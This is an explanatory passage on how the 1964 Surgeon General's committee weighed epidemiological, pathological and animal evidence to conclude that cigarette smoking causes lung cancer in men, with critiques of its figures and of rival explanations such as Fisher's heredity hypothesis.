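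A comparison that ignored age could be badly wrong. If the non-smokers in the same study contributed 100,000 man-years in the younger group and 400,000 in the older one, 85 of them would die. Smokers and non-smokers would each have 500,000 man-years in total, so dividing 400 deaths by 85 would give a ratio of only 4.7. The smokers in the real studies were somewhat younger than the non-smokers, so ignoring age would have made smoking look safer than it was.

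Cochran's tables give expected deaths calculated this way, usually in five-year age groups. Together, the seven studies had 1,833 observed deaths and 170.3 expected, which gives the ratio of 10.8. (The text of chapter 9 gives 10.4, which does not match the committee's own tables.) Pooling the studies gives the largest ones the most weight, so the committee also reported the median of the seven ratios, 11.7.

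### Consistency

The committee wanted to see whether different methods led to the same answer. The 29 retrospective studies came from nine countries and varied widely in design. Some researchers interviewed hospital patients, others wrote to the relatives of people who had died, and one pair compared doctors who had died of lung cancer with doctors who had died of certain other cancers. The comparison groups included healthy residents, accident victims and patients with various illnesses.

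In every study of men, the lung cancer patients included proportionately more heavy smokers and fewer non-smokers than the comparison group. All but one of these differences were large enough to rule out chance. The exception was in a study from Liverpool, where non-smokers made up 5.4% of the men with lung cancer and 6.5% of the others. Doll and Hill found a much clearer gap, with non-smokers making up 0.5% of 1,357 men with lung cancer and 4.5% of the same number of other patients.

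The one contrary result was for women in a 1957 American study, where 83% of those with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 73% of those without it. The researchers got no answers for half of the women with lung cancer, so the committee had good reason to give this result little weight.

Later writers count the retrospective studies differently. Parascandola and colleagues pooled 24 of them according to their table, or 25 according to their text. They left out the three studies on the committee's list that covered only women, and any study that did not give the actual numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Their table counts every study as positive, but they report odds ratios for single studies ranging from 0.8 to 35.4, and a ratio of 0.8 would mean that smokers had slightly less lung cancer than non-smokers. They did not adjust for age, so their figure for a study can differ from what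 the original researchers found, but they do not explain the contradiction.

All seven prospective studies also found more lung cancer among smokers. In contrast, two American Tobacco Company studies found that tobacco workers smoked heavily but had no higher death rate than the general population. The committee dismissed both for "major defects". Almost any workforce looks healthier than the public, because employers do not hire people who are already seriously ill and workers who become permanently ill leave their jobs. The researchers had not compared the smokers in the workforce with the non-smokers.

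The men in the prospective studies were unusually healthy too. Even those who smoked a pack or more a day had a death rate slightly below the average for white American men. But in those studies both smokers and non-smokers came from the same healthy group, so the comparison between them was much fairer.

The committee also mentioned a study of Seventh Day Adventists, a religious group whose members seldom smoke. The researchers found only a tenth of the lung cancer cases they expected among the men. Adventists seldom drink either, and probably differ from their neighbours in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

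The committee could think of only one bias that might affect all these studies, a trait that people inherit or acquire early in life, and it examined that possibility separately.

### Strength

The ratio of 10.8 was the committee's main measure of strength. The range from 4.9 to 20.2 is wide partly because few non-smokers died of lung cancer. Only three of the British doctors who died of it were non-smokers, and the expected figure of 6.4 rests on those three. If the true figure was nine and only three died by chance, the expected deaths would triple to 19.2 and the ratio would fall from 20.2 to 6.7. The British study is therefore good evidence that the risk is several times higher than normal, but it is too imprecise to be good evidence that the risk is twentyfold.

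The committee also listed estimates of relative risk from nine of the retrospective studies. The overall figures for men ran from about 5 to 14, which the committee considered very close to the prospective results. That slightly overstates the agreement, since the pooled odds ratio that Parascandola and colleagues calculated is only half the prospective figure of 10.8. The retrospective estimates were probably lower partly because many researchers drew their comparison groups from hospital patients, some of whom had other illnesses that smoking causes.

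The committee estimated that average cigarette smokers were nine or ten times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least 20 times as likely.

The committee judged strength by ratios rather than by the number of extra deaths, following an argument from the 1959 review by Cornfield and his co-authors. The two measures rank diseases differently. In the seven studies, smokers had about 1,660 more lung cancer deaths than expected, but about 4,750 more deaths from coronary artery disease, so a health officer who wanted to save lives would worry more about coronary disease. But the ratio for coronary disease was only 1.7, which could result from a fairly modest difference between smokers and non-smokers in some other respect. Nobody had found another difference large enough to produce a ratio of ten, as seen in lung cancer.

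### Specificity

Specificity was the hardest criterion to meet. In the seven studies, cigarette smokers' death rate from all causes together was 68% higher than expected, and they died more often than expected from most of the 24 causes that Cochran listed. Critics of the case against cigarettes argued that something linked to so many diseases was unlikely to be the real cause of any of them.

The committee replied that tobacco smoke is a mixture of many substances, and that even a single substance can harm several organs. It added that many of the other ratios were small, and that some might be due to how people had joined the studies. Smokers also had no clear excess of deaths from some diseases, such as cancer of the rectum (a ratio of 1.0) and of the intestines (0.9). The committee thought this made the large excesses more meaningful, since general frailty among smokers should have raised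 every ratio.

These replies show that causing many diseases does not count against smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but they do not show that the link is specific. To claim that it was, the committee defined specificity as how well one thing predicts the other. For example, a pathologist who finds a certain kind of damage in a lung can be almost sure of finding the tuberculosis bacillus. A doctor whose patient has a stiff neck and a fever can be much less sure of polio, because several other infections cause the same symptoms. By this standard lung cancer was a good predictor of smoking, and the committee wrote that about 90% of lung cancer in men was "associated with cigarette smoking".

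It did not explain how it got this figure, but in the same passage it gave 61 to 64% for coronary disease, based on ratios of 1.6 to 1.8. Both results fit a formula in which the ratio is divided by the sum of the ratio and one. If half of all men smoke, this formula gives the share of deaths that occur among smokers, not the share that smoking causes. If smoking were harmless, the ratio would be 1, and the formula would still give 50%.

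At a ratio of ten, 10 of every 11 lung cancer deaths occur among smokers, and one of those 10 would have happened anyway. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 in 11, or 82%. The same calculation for coronary disease, with a ratio of 1.7, gives only 26%. If the committee's figures are read as the share of deaths that smoking caused, its 90% for lung cancer is fairly close, but its figure for coronary disease is more than double what it should be.

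The prediction also works in only one direction, because most smokers never get lung cancer, even though most men with lung cancer had smoked. The 90% is calculated directly from the mortality ratio, so it adds nothing to the evidence on strength. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that specificity could not be entirely separated from strength, but it still concluded that the association had a "high degree of specificity".

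The committee had better evidence of a specific link, which it discussed elsewhere in the chapter. The Norwegian pathologist Leiv Kreyberg divided lung cancers by cell type. His first group consisted mainly of epidermoid and small-cell cancers, and his second mainly of adenocarcinomas, which arise from gland cells. Doll and Hill sent him slides from 933 British patients, and he sorted them without knowing who had smoked. Smoking was strongly linked to the first group, while the non-smokers mostly had adenocarcinomas. Patients exaggerating how much they had smoked would not explain this difference, because they did not know their cancer's cell type.

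Kreyberg also thought that the ratio between the two groups would show how much lung cancer had increased in a place. In April 1963 he and several American pathologists tested his ideas on slides from different parts of the United States. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, each examined the slides independently. The American pathologists agreed that his classification was reliable but rejected the ratio as a measure of the increase, and Kreyberg accepted this. In Dorn's study of veterans, men who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day had 31 times the non-smokers' death rate from cancers in the first group, but also seven times their death rate from cancers in the second.

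### Temporal relationship

The committee wrote only that smoking met the condition on the order of events "at least superficially", even though American men typically started to smoke at 18 or 19 and lung cancer usually appeared decades later.

The committee was cautious about whether smoking came before the cancer, because doctors can date a cancer's diagnosis but not its beginning. The nineteenth-century pathologist Julius Cohnheim had suggested that tumours grow from primitive cells that are present in the body long before the disease appears. If he was right, a man's lung cancer might have begun before he started smoking. The committee could not exclude this, but it noted that nobody had produced evidence of a lung cancer that began before the patient took up smoking.

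The prospective studies give a further reason to doubt that the cancer came first. If undetected cancers had made men smoke, those men would have tended to die soon after a study began, so the mortality ratio would have started high and then fallen. Instead, it rose from 9.9 after three years to 12.0 after six in Dorn's study, and from 9.0 after ten and a half months to 9.6 after 22 in Hammond's new study. The committee used these figures to answer a different objection, about sick people joining the studies, but they are just as useful here.

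### Coherence with the pattern of the disease

Parascandola and colleagues note that the committee gave more space to coherence than to any other criterion. Doll had compared 11 countries and found that men died of lung cancer more often in 1950 where people had smoked more cigarettes in 1930, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The United States fit poorly because its death rate was low for the number of cigarettes Americans smoked. Doll suggested that this was because Americans were younger on average and smoked less of each cigarette. Later measurements supported the second explanation, since American smokers left butts 30.9 millimetres long, compared with 18.7 millimetres for British smokers. The committee was still right to treat such comparisons as the crudest sort of evidence, since Doll had only 11 countries to compare.

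The difference between the sexes was more informative. Critics had asked why so few women got lung cancer if women smoked too. In a 1955 US survey, about 23% of men had never smoked, compared with 67.5% of women. Women had taken up cigarettes in large numbers only in the 1920s and 1930s, so few had smoked for long. Among people over 55, nearly 7% of men but only 0.6% of women smoked more than a pack a day. In Britain, five times as many men as women died of lung cancer, but allowing for smoking habits reduced the ratio to 1.4.

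The statisticians William Haenszel and Michael Shimkin tested this more strictly. They applied the relative risks from the published studies to the smoking habits in the 1955 survey, and calculated how many men would be expected to die of lung cancer for every woman. Their result was quite close to the real ratio in the US population. This is better evidence than a general resemblance between two trends, because the calculated ratio could have differed from the real one.

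City dwellers died of lung cancer more often than country people, and smoking explained only part of the difference. In England and Wales, the epidemiologist Percy Stocks found that among non-smokers the urban death rate was 2.3 times the rural one, which suggests that something else in towns, such as dirty air, also caused some lung cancer. Among heavy smokers the gap disappeared. Smokers had much higher rates than non-smokers in both town and country, so the urban excess did not rule out smoking as a cause.

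The differences between social classes fitted less well. In New Haven, Connecticut, the poorest group had 40% more lung cancer than expected. Poorer people in Britain smoked more, but the American figures were less clear, and the committee admitted that differences in smoking did not seem large enough to explain the gap.

### Heavier smokers, early starters and men who quit

If smoking causes lung cancer, men who smoke more should die of it more often. The committee had mortality ratios from four of the prospective studies, broken down by the number of cigarettes smoked a day.

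| Cigarettes a day | British doctors | Men in nine states | US veterans | Canadian pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 to 20 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| 21 to 39 | 43.7 (all over 20) | 15.9 | 18.1 | 15.1 (all over 20) |
| 40 or more | | 21.7 | 23.3 | |

The ratio rises at every step in all four studies. The 43.7 for British doctors is uncertain because it depends on the same three deaths among non-smokers. The rise from 4.4 to 43.7 is more reliable because it compares smokers with other smokers, and both figures share any error from those three deaths.

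There was less evidence on the age at which people started smoking. Compared with non-smokers, men who took up cigarettes before they were 20 had about twice the death rate, and those who started after 25 had a rate about 35% higher, but these figures cover deaths from all causes. The prospective studies did not yet have enough lung cancer deaths to divide by starting age, so for lung cancer the committee had to rely on a few retrospective studies. In a Finnish study, 17% of the men with lung cancer had begun to smoke before the age of ten, compared with 6.5% of the comparison group. Three other studies of men also found that the patients had started younger. A German study and two studies of women found no difference.

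The evidence on inhaling was the most awkward. Smoke drawn into the lungs should do more harm there than smoke that stays in the mouth. But when Doll and Hill asked their hospital patients whether they inhaled, those with lung cancer were no more likely to do so than the others. Four later studies of men did find more inhalers among the lung cancer patients. In two of them, however, the extra risk from inhaling shrank as the number of cigarettes rose, and the committee wrote that it had "no immediate explanation" for this.

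People may be poor judges of how deeply they inhale, and the committee suggested that a more objective measure might solve the puzzle. There was some indirect support from data on pipe and cigar smokers, who seldom inhaled and whose mortality ratio for lung cancer was only 1.7. But they also smoked a different product, so this evidence is not conclusive.

The committee also wrote that its evidence on "dose" showed the greatest coherence with the known facts of the disease. This fairly describes the figures on the number of cigarettes smoked but overstates how well the findings on starting age and inhaling agreed.

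Men who had given up cigarettes had a lower risk of lung cancer than those who still smoked. In the four studies with separate figures for former smokers, 145 of them died of lung cancer, compared with 30.4 expected at non-smokers' rates, a ratio of 4.8. Hammond and Horn found that men who had stopped within the previous ten years had almost the same risk as current smokers, and only those who had stopped earlier had a clearly lower risk. Doll and Hill found a lower risk even among doctors who had stopped more recently.

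These figures may understate the benefit of quitting, because many people quit when they are already ill. In Hammond's new study, more than 60% of the men who had quit within the past year gave a disease or physical complaint as one of their reasons. But the committee also acknowledged that men who manage to quit may differ from those who do not.

### Auerbach's slides

The population studies could not show what smoke does inside the lung, and tobacco smoke had mostly failed to produce lung cancer in animal experiments. The committee therefore relied on the pathologist Oscar Auerbach, who had examined the windpipes and bronchi (the main airways of the lungs) of 402 men after their deaths. He read the slides without knowing how much each man had smoked.

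Auerbach and his colleagues looked for three changes in the lining of the airways: loss of cilia, the tiny hairs that move mucus out of the lungs; extra layers of cells; and atypical cells, whose nuclei varied in size and shape and stained unusually dark. In the worst damage short of invasive cancer, the cilia were gone and the thickened lining consisted entirely of atypical cells.

The team never found this worst damage in men who had not smoked regularly. It appeared in 0.3% of the slides from men who smoked less than half a pack a day, 0.8% for half a pack to a pack, 4.3% for one to two packs and 11.4% for two packs or more. Among men who had died of lung cancer, the figure was 14.3%, not much higher than among the heaviest smokers without cancer.

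Other comparisons fitted this pattern. In one, Auerbach's team compared three groups of 25 men (non-smokers, pipe smokers and cigarette smokers) matched for age, occupation and residence. They found atypical cells in 0.7% of the slides from non-smokers, 38.2% of those from pipe smokers and 89.5% of those from cigarette smokers. They also studied 72 men who had smoked for at least ten years and then stopped for at least five. These men had less damage than current smokers, and 43 of them had cells with disintegrating nuclei, which the team did not find in current smokers or non-smokers. The lining seemed to recover after men stopped smoking, which would help explain why former smokers had less lung cancer.

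Auerbach examined the airways of men who had already died, so he could not watch healthy cells turn into atypical ones and then into a tumour. The committee pointed out that extra layers of cells also occur in people with pneumonia, not only in smokers, and that similar changes can be reversed. It based its case that the worst damage was a step towards cancer on two other findings. Pathologists had often seen the same damage elsewhere in the lungs of people with lung cancer, and researchers who used radioactive materials and other agents to cause lung cancer in animals had seen similar changes before the tumours appeared.

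To check Auerbach's work, Emmanuel Farber, Cochran and Peter Hamill, the medical coordinator, spent two days in his laboratory, according to LeMaistre and colleagues. At the March 1963 meeting, Walter Burdette raised doubts about similar research by a colleague at Utah, and these applied to Auerbach's work too. He asked whether damage really progressed from one stage to the next, and whether the researchers had good information on the patients' smoking and their exposure to hazards at work.

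The Toronto meeting of 26 May 1963, where Auerbach showed his slides, evidently strengthened Hamill's belief that smoking causes lung cancer, and probably that of the members who attended. Most of them were doctors or laboratory scientists, and the slides gave them evidence of damage they could see under a microscope, as well as the evidence in tables of death rates.

In its report, the committee cautiously concluded that some of the advanced damage in smokers' bronchi was "probably premalignant", meaning probably a stage in the development of cancer. The bronchial evidence still added something the other evidence lacked, because it showed that smokers' airways grew more abnormal the more they smoked and less abnormal after they stopped. An inherited tendency might explain why smokers got more cancer, but it would also have to explain these changes.

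### The conclusion on men

The committee agreed on its verdict in October 1963. In the published version, it wrote that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men" and that the effect of smoking "far outweighs all other factors". The second phrase refers to the size of the effect in the whole population. Some groups, such as nickel refinery workers, faced a high risk from their jobs but were far too few to account for the national rise in lung cancer.

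The committee added that the risk increased with the number of cigarettes and the years of smoking, and that it fell when people stopped. It found that pipe and cigar smokers as a group had a higher risk than non-smokers but a much lower one than cigarette smokers. It wrote only that the evidence for women, though less extensive, pointed in the same direction. None of the seven prospective studies had yet produced results for women.

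## How did the committee answer the rival explanations?

An association can meet all five criteria and still have an explanation other than smoking. Some critics doubted that lung cancer had become more common. Others thought the studies had compared the wrong people, and some blamed air pollution or heredity. According to *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, critics first attacked the retrospective studies and then criticized the prospective ones in similar ways.

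An experiment could have settled most of the argument. Lilienfeld (1962), in *The Case Against the Cigarette*, described two. Researchers could assign children at random to smoke or not and wait decades for the results, or they could assign smokers at random to stop or continue. He called the first quite impractical. He doubted that anyone could complete the second either, but thought somebody should find out whether it could be done. Without such experiments, the committee had to test each rival explanation against less decisive evidence.

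### Was the rise in lung cancer real?

Doctors diagnosed lung cancer much less reliably in 1914 than in 1950, so better diagnosis might explain some of the increase. The epidemiologist Alexander Gilliam calculated that if just 2% of the deaths that doctors attributed to tuberculosis in 1914 were really lung cancer, the increase by 1950 would shrink from 26-fold to 8-fold in men, and from 7-fold to 1.3-fold in women.

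A small error matters this much because tuberculosis was so common. Suppose that for every 1,000 men recorded as dying of tuberculosis, 9 were recorded as dying of lung cancer. Reclassifying 2% of the tuberculosis deaths as lung cancer would raise the lung cancer count from 9 to 29, more than tripling it.

The committee accepted that diagnosis had improved and looked for places where it had changed little. In upstate New York, a cancer register recorded 17.8 new cases of lung cancer per 100,000 men in 1947 and 41.0 in 1960, although diagnostic methods had not advanced significantly in between. A tuberculosis clinic in Copenhagen used virtually the same procedures from 1941 to 1950, and its doctors found lung cancer rising among men about as fast as in the national register.

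For earlier years the committee had to rely on autopsies. Pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital found 17 lung cancers in 5,300 autopsies between 1892 and 1929, and 172 in 5,000 autopsies between 1956 and 1961. The hospital performed autopsies on 33% of its dead in the first period and 68% in the second, so the two groups may not be quite comparable. The male death rate also rose from 1.5 times the female rate in 1930 to more than six times by about 1960. Better diagnosis does not easily explain this change, since doctors should have become better at finding the disease in women too.

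The committee's answer was strong for the years after 1940 but weaker for earlier decades, because nobody could say how much of the earlier rise was real. The comparison of smokers with non-smokers did not depend on whether the rise was real, because doctors diagnosed both groups in the same years with the same methods. Hammond and Horn also found a higher mortality ratio for confirmed cases of lung cancer than for doubtful ones, so mistaken diagnoses had probably hidden part of the difference between smokers and non-smokers. But the committee's main argument against heredity did depend on the rise being real.

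### Who was missing from the studies?

Joseph Berkson argued that hospital studies would mislead if smokers with lung cancer were more likely to enter hospital than non-smokers with the disease. The committee replied that nearly all lung cancer patients went into hospital, and Berkson conceded that this would reduce the bias. Some researchers had also studied every case or death in an area, whether or not the person had been in hospital.

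Another worry was that illness, or an interviewer who knew the diagnosis, might distort a patient's account of his smoking. Doll and Hill's study happened to test this, because some patients first thought to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Their smoking histories resembled those of the comparison group, not those of the patients who did have lung cancer. In an American study, staff took smoking histories before anyone had made a diagnosis and still found the association. These are strong answers because both studies removed the suspected source of error.

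The prospective studies were weak in a different way, because many men never replied. Researchers got usable answers from 85% of the Californians in risky occupations, but from only 68% of the British doctors, 57% of the Canadian pensioners and 56% of the American Legion members.

Berkson showed how this could create an association where none exists. In his example, smokers and non-smokers die at the same rate. Half of the seriously ill men refuse to take part, whether or not they smoke. Among the other men, hardly any non-smokers refuse, but about a third of the smokers do. The refusals therefore remove mainly sick men from the non-smokers, but both sick and healthy men from the smokers. The remaining non-smokers look unusually healthy, and the smokers appear to die at 1.5 times the non-smokers' rate.

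The committee thought the direction of these assumptions was reasonable, and it had some evidence about the missing men. Dorn's team had sent US veterans a questionnaire in 1954, and 68% of them answered. A second questionnaire in 1957 brought in another 17%. In 1958 the non-smokers who had answered late died at 1.35 times the rate of those who had answered early. Among smokers the ratio was only 1.18, so answering late was linked to higher mortality more strongly among non-smokers, as assumed. But in Berkson's example, the missing non-smokers had to die at more than 38 times the rate of those who answered.

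In the chapter on death rates, which was Cochran's responsibility, the committee calculated how large a more realistic bias could be. It assumed that out of every 100 men, 34 smokers and 34 non-smokers replied, while 18 smokers and 14 non-smokers did not. It also assumed that the death rate of all 100 men was 10% higher than that of the men who replied, and that smokers who did not reply had a 10% higher death rate than those who did.

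These assumptions determine the death rate of the missing non-smokers. Suppose a study finds a mortality ratio of 10, with the death rate of the non-smokers who replied set at 1. The men who replied have an average rate of 5.5, so the rate for all 100 men is 6.05. For the overall rate to be that high, the missing men must average 7.2. The missing smokers have a rate of 11, so the missing non-smokers must have a rate of 2.4.

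| | Replied | Did not reply | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Smokers | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Ratio | 10.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

The true ratio in this example is 7.4 instead of 10. The Public Health Service report allowed for slightly more bias and said that a ratio of 10 might be too high by 3. The committee also tried a harsher assumption, that missing smokers were no more likely to die than other smokers, which would lower the ratio to about 5.6.

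So non-response could plausibly explain only part of the high lung cancer ratio. Berkson's objection was more serious for smaller ratios. The same calculation reduces the ratio for deaths from all causes from 1.7 to between 1.4 and 1.5, and the committee acknowledged that non-response alone might account for a ratio of 1.3.

The calculation had two gaps. It used death rates from all causes, because nobody knew how often the missing men died of lung cancer. It also could not cover Hammond's two studies, which included more than half of the men. His volunteers had enrolled their own acquaintances, so he had no fixed list from which to count the missing. But both studies excluded people who were already ill, which makes Berkson's mechanism less likely to apply.

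Hammond's second study also had the best evidence on whether smokers died more often because they lived differently. He recorded more than 20 other characteristics and paired cigarette smokers with non-smokers of similar height, education, religion, drinking habits, residence and exposure to hazards at work. Over about 22 months, 1.64% of the smokers died, compared with 0.88% of the non-smokers. This ratio of 1.9 was about the same as in the whole study, so the matched characteristics explained almost none of the excess deaths among smokers.

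Hammond also compared the death rates of heavy smokers who inhaled and non-smokers in 71 subgroups, such as men who took tranquillisers and men who took no exercise. The lowest ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' death rates was 1.57, among men with a history of serious disease. This is good evidence that the characteristics he measured don't explain the smokers' higher death rates, but it comes from one study and concerns deaths from all causes, not lung cancer alone.

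### The healthy tobacco workers

The two American Tobacco Company studies found no excess deaths among workers who smoked heavily, which seemed to contradict all the other evidence. If cigarettes were as dangerous as the committee believed, the effect should have been especially easy to see in a factory full of heavy smokers.

The committee dismissed both studies in one paragraph, partly because the researchers had compared the workers with the general population.

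Hammond's second study shows how badly such a comparison can mislead. After adjustment for age, men over 35 who smoked at least a pack a day died at a rate of 19.2 per 1,000 a year, 50% higher than the rate of 12.8 among non-smokers in the same study. But the rate for all white American men was 22.9, so comparing the heavy smokers with them would suggest that heavy smoking lowered the death rate by 16%.

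The committee was therefore right to give the worker studies almost no weight. They do not show that smoking harmed the workers, but they could easily have missed even a large harm. The company could have answered the question by comparing smokers and non-smokers among its own workers.

### Dirty air and dangerous jobs

Air pollution was a serious rival explanation because it had increased along with smoking and was worst in cities, where lung cancer was most common. The researchers Eastcott and Dean also found high rates of lung cancer among people who had moved from Britain to New Zealand, South Africa and Australia. They suggested that years of breathing Britain's smoky air had harmed the migrants before they left.

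The migrants might also have taken their smoking habits with them, and the early studies did not record how much each person smoked. Dean corrected this in a later South African study. Among people who smoked similar amounts, the lung cancer rate differed twofold depending on the country they came from. Among people from the same country, the risk rose between threefold and twentyfold as they smoked more. Dean still emphasised air pollution, although smoking made the larger difference in his own figures.

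In a paper he presented in August 1963, the English epidemiologist Percy Stocks tried to estimate how much lung cancer was due to smoking and how much to air pollution. He used data on age, smoking, air pollution and years spent in town and country. His model was consistent with cigarettes causing about two-thirds of men's lung cancer deaths in Belfast and polluted air causing the other third. For Dublin, the shares were 75% and 25%. The committee called this a useful approach but not proof.

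Some jobs carried a clear risk of lung cancer, but too few men did them to explain the national rise. Nickel refinery workers had five times as much lung cancer as men in other jobs in the same area, and 150 times as much cancer of the nose. Studies also found more lung cancer than expected among uranium miners and chromate, asbestos and coal gas workers. The researchers had not collected smoking histories, so the committee could not tell how much cigarettes had added to the danger.

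Researchers had looked at many other possible causes. In France, Denoix and colleagues compared 160 characteristics and found that exposure to war gas doubled the risk of lung cancer even among men with similar smoking habits. Evidence on whether earlier bronchitis raised the risk was mixed. Studies of coffee, alcohol and diet found some associations, but none of these factors more than doubled the risk.

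The committee concluded that living in cities and working in some jobs probably caused some lung cancer. This did not conflict with its verdict, because it had never said that smoking was the only cause. Smokers had far more lung cancer than non-smokers in both town and country, which was strong evidence that polluted air could not replace cigarettes as the main explanation. The committee had much less evidence on how many deaths polluted air caused, and it gave no figure of its own.

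### Why did animals not get lung cancer?

Laboratory scientists objected that animals that breathe cigarette smoke should develop lung cancer if smoke causes it, but nobody had reported a case. Mice that inhaled smoke developed inflamed airways and some abnormal cells, which went away when the exposure stopped. Some strains of mice often develop lung tumours without smoke, but these tumours are usually benign and do not resemble most human lung cancers.

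Rockey and colleagues came closest to success by painting tobacco tar on dogs' windpipes three to five times a week. They reported invasive cancer in one of 137 dogs and very early cancer in three, but no other laboratory had confirmed their results.

Painting tar on skin worked better. Wynder and colleagues applied it to the shaved backs of mice three times a week, usually for 15 months. They needed more than 5 grams a year to produce skin cancer. Many laboratories produced tumours this way, but several others got none.

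Tobacco smoke contains benzo(a)pyrene, a hydrocarbon that causes cancer in many species, but far too little of it to explain the tar's effect. Some scientists suspected that other substances in smoke made the hydrocarbons more potent. The committee acknowledged that nobody yet understood how these mixtures worked over a long period.

The committee's main reply was that a failed experiment does not show that a substance is harmless to humans. Species and organs differ in sensitivity, and no experiment had reproduced the way people smoke. Researchers had produced the right kind of cancer in rats and hamsters by putting hydrocarbons of the type found in smoke directly into their lungs, so animal lungs could develop it. People who worked with soot and tar, which contain some of the same hydrocarbons, also got skin cancer.

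Asbestos is a useful comparison because researchers could easily scar animals' lungs with it but had not managed to give the animals lung cancer, even though Doll had found a significant excess of lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers. Similarly, Lilienfeld pointed out that everyone accepted that aniline dyes caused bladder cancer in workers, although nobody knew how the dyes turned a normal cell into a cancerous one.

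These replies explain why the failures did not refute the case against cigarettes, but they do not make up for the missing evidence. The committee had to judge how much that gap mattered. It counted the skin experiments as support and gave the failed smoke experiments little weight. This may look one-sided, but the committee also stated that success in one species proves nothing about another, and that animal tests could provide only supporting evidence about humans. Its verdict rested mainly on studies of people, so it could have reached the same conclusion without the mouse experiments.

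### Fisher's hypothesis about heredity

The statistician R. A. Fisher offered the explanation that was hardest to test. He suggested that some people inherit genes that make them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If he was right, the agreement between the studies did not show that smoking causes lung cancer, and giving up cigarettes would not prevent it.

Studies of twins gave him some support. Identical twins had similar smoking habits more often than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking. But for his hypothesis to be right, the same genes also had to cause lung cancer, and nobody had collected enough medical histories of twins with known smoking habits to test this.

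Fisher also emphasized Doll and Hill's awkward finding on inhaling. Lilienfeld thought the later studies that disagreed with it were an adequate answer, but the committee was less satisfied.

The committee's main argument against a purely genetic explanation was the rise in lung cancer. The committee found it "almost inconceivable" that human genes had changed in the same way in many countries within a few decades. A supporter of Fisher could reply that some new substance other than tobacco was causing cancer in people who had the smokers' genes. The committee answered that exposure to this substance would have to correlate with lung cancer as closely as cigarette smoking did, and also correlate highly with smoking; nobody had found such a substance.

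This answer is slightly too strong. If everyone breathed the new substance but only people with the smokers' genes were sensitive to it, smokers would not need to breathe more of it than anyone else. The rise in lung cancer therefore did not refute Fisher, but to explain it his supporters had to assume an unknown substance as well as unknown genes.

Fisher's explanation also could not easily account for why men who had stopped smoking had less lung cancer than men who carried on, since giving up cigarettes does not change a man's genes. His supporters would have to assume that quitters had been born with a lower risk, and also explain why the risk was lower still among men who had stopped long ago. The committee admitted that the ability to quit might be partly inherited, so this evidence was not conclusive. Lilienfeld's second experiment would have removed the doubt, because the people who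 stopped would have been chosen at random.

The genetic hypothesis became even more complicated when applied to pipe and cigar smokers, who had high rates of cancer of the mouth and larynx but only a slightly raised rate of lung cancer. Fisher's supporters would have to propose one set of genes that predisposed people to both cigarette smoking and lung cancer, and another that predisposed them to both tobacco use in any form and cancer of the mouth and larynx. The committee called such requirements "unrealistic".

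The committee had little direct evidence on heredity. The best came from Hammond, who had asked men how long their parents and grandparents had lived. Over about 22 months, 21.1 per 1,000 non-smokers from short-lived families died, compared with 27.1 per 1,000 heavy smokers from long-lived families. Smoking evidently mattered more than family background in this comparison, but the lifespan of a man's relatives is a crude measure of his genes and a poor guide to lung cancer in particular.

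Lilienfeld had also reviewed the known differences between smokers and non-smokers. Smokers drank more alcohol and black coffee, changed jobs more often, played more sports, and more often had a parent with high blood pressure or heart disease. By the argument Cornfield and his colleagues made in 1959, none of these differences was nearly big enough to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

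For deaths from all causes, the committee was more willing to accept that heredity might play a part. It thought that men who became regular smokers might be naturally somewhat less hardy than others. It knew of no way to measure this effect, but guessed that it was moderate or small, by analogy with psychological and physical tests in which smokers and non-smokers overlapped a great deal. An effect of that size would matter little for a tenfold mortality ratio but could matter a lot for a ratio of 1.3 or 1.7.

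The Public Health Service report concluded that genetic factors in lung cancer "play a minor role compared to the contribution of the smoking habit". None of the committee's arguments against Fisher was decisive alone, but together they showed that his hypothesis needed a new assumption for almost every fact that smoking explained directly.

Later studies of identical twins supplied the evidence the committee lacked. When only one twin smoked, that twin was several times more likely to get lung cancer. In 2008 geneticists found variants linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was partly right about shared genes. But each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to explain the tenfold difference between smokers and nonsmokers.

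## Why did the committee call smoking a cause of lung cancer in men but not of other diseases?

The committee did blame tobacco for a few diseases besides lung cancer in men. In its 1964 report, it called cigarettes the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States, blamed them for cancer of the larynx in men, and said pipe smoking appeared to cause lip cancer. Smokers also died more often than non-smokers of many other diseases, but for most of these the committee accepted an association and declined to call it causal. These decisions show more about how it used its five criteria than the lung cancer verdict does, because the evidence on lung cancer would have passed almost any reasonable test.

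### Four cancers compared

Parascandola and colleagues used the verdicts to work out which criteria had mattered in practice. They compared the 1964 report with the Surgeon General's 1982 report on cancer, which said it used the same five criteria. They examined six verdicts, four from 1964 (on lung, larynx, oesophagus and bladder cancer) and two from 1982 (on oesophagus and bladder cancer). For each cancer, they pooled the results of the retrospective studies that the two reports cited, using a method that allows the true odds ratio to differ from study to study.

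| Cancer, 1964 | Retrospective studies | Pooled odds ratio | Mortality ratio in the seven prospective studies | Called causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 24 | 5.43 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Larynx | 10 | 4.52 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Oesophagus | 6 | 2.38 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 4 | 2.28 | 1.9 | No |

The committee had the mortality ratios but never saw these odds ratios, which Parascandola and colleagues calculated about forty years later.

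They concluded that strength and coherence had mattered most. The pooled odds ratio was above 3 for all three causal verdicts (lung and larynx in 1964, oesophagus in 1982) and below 3 for all three refusals. Pathologists had also found abnormal tissue in smokers for each causal verdict, while the two reports cited no such studies for the refusals. Animal experiments seem to have made no difference.

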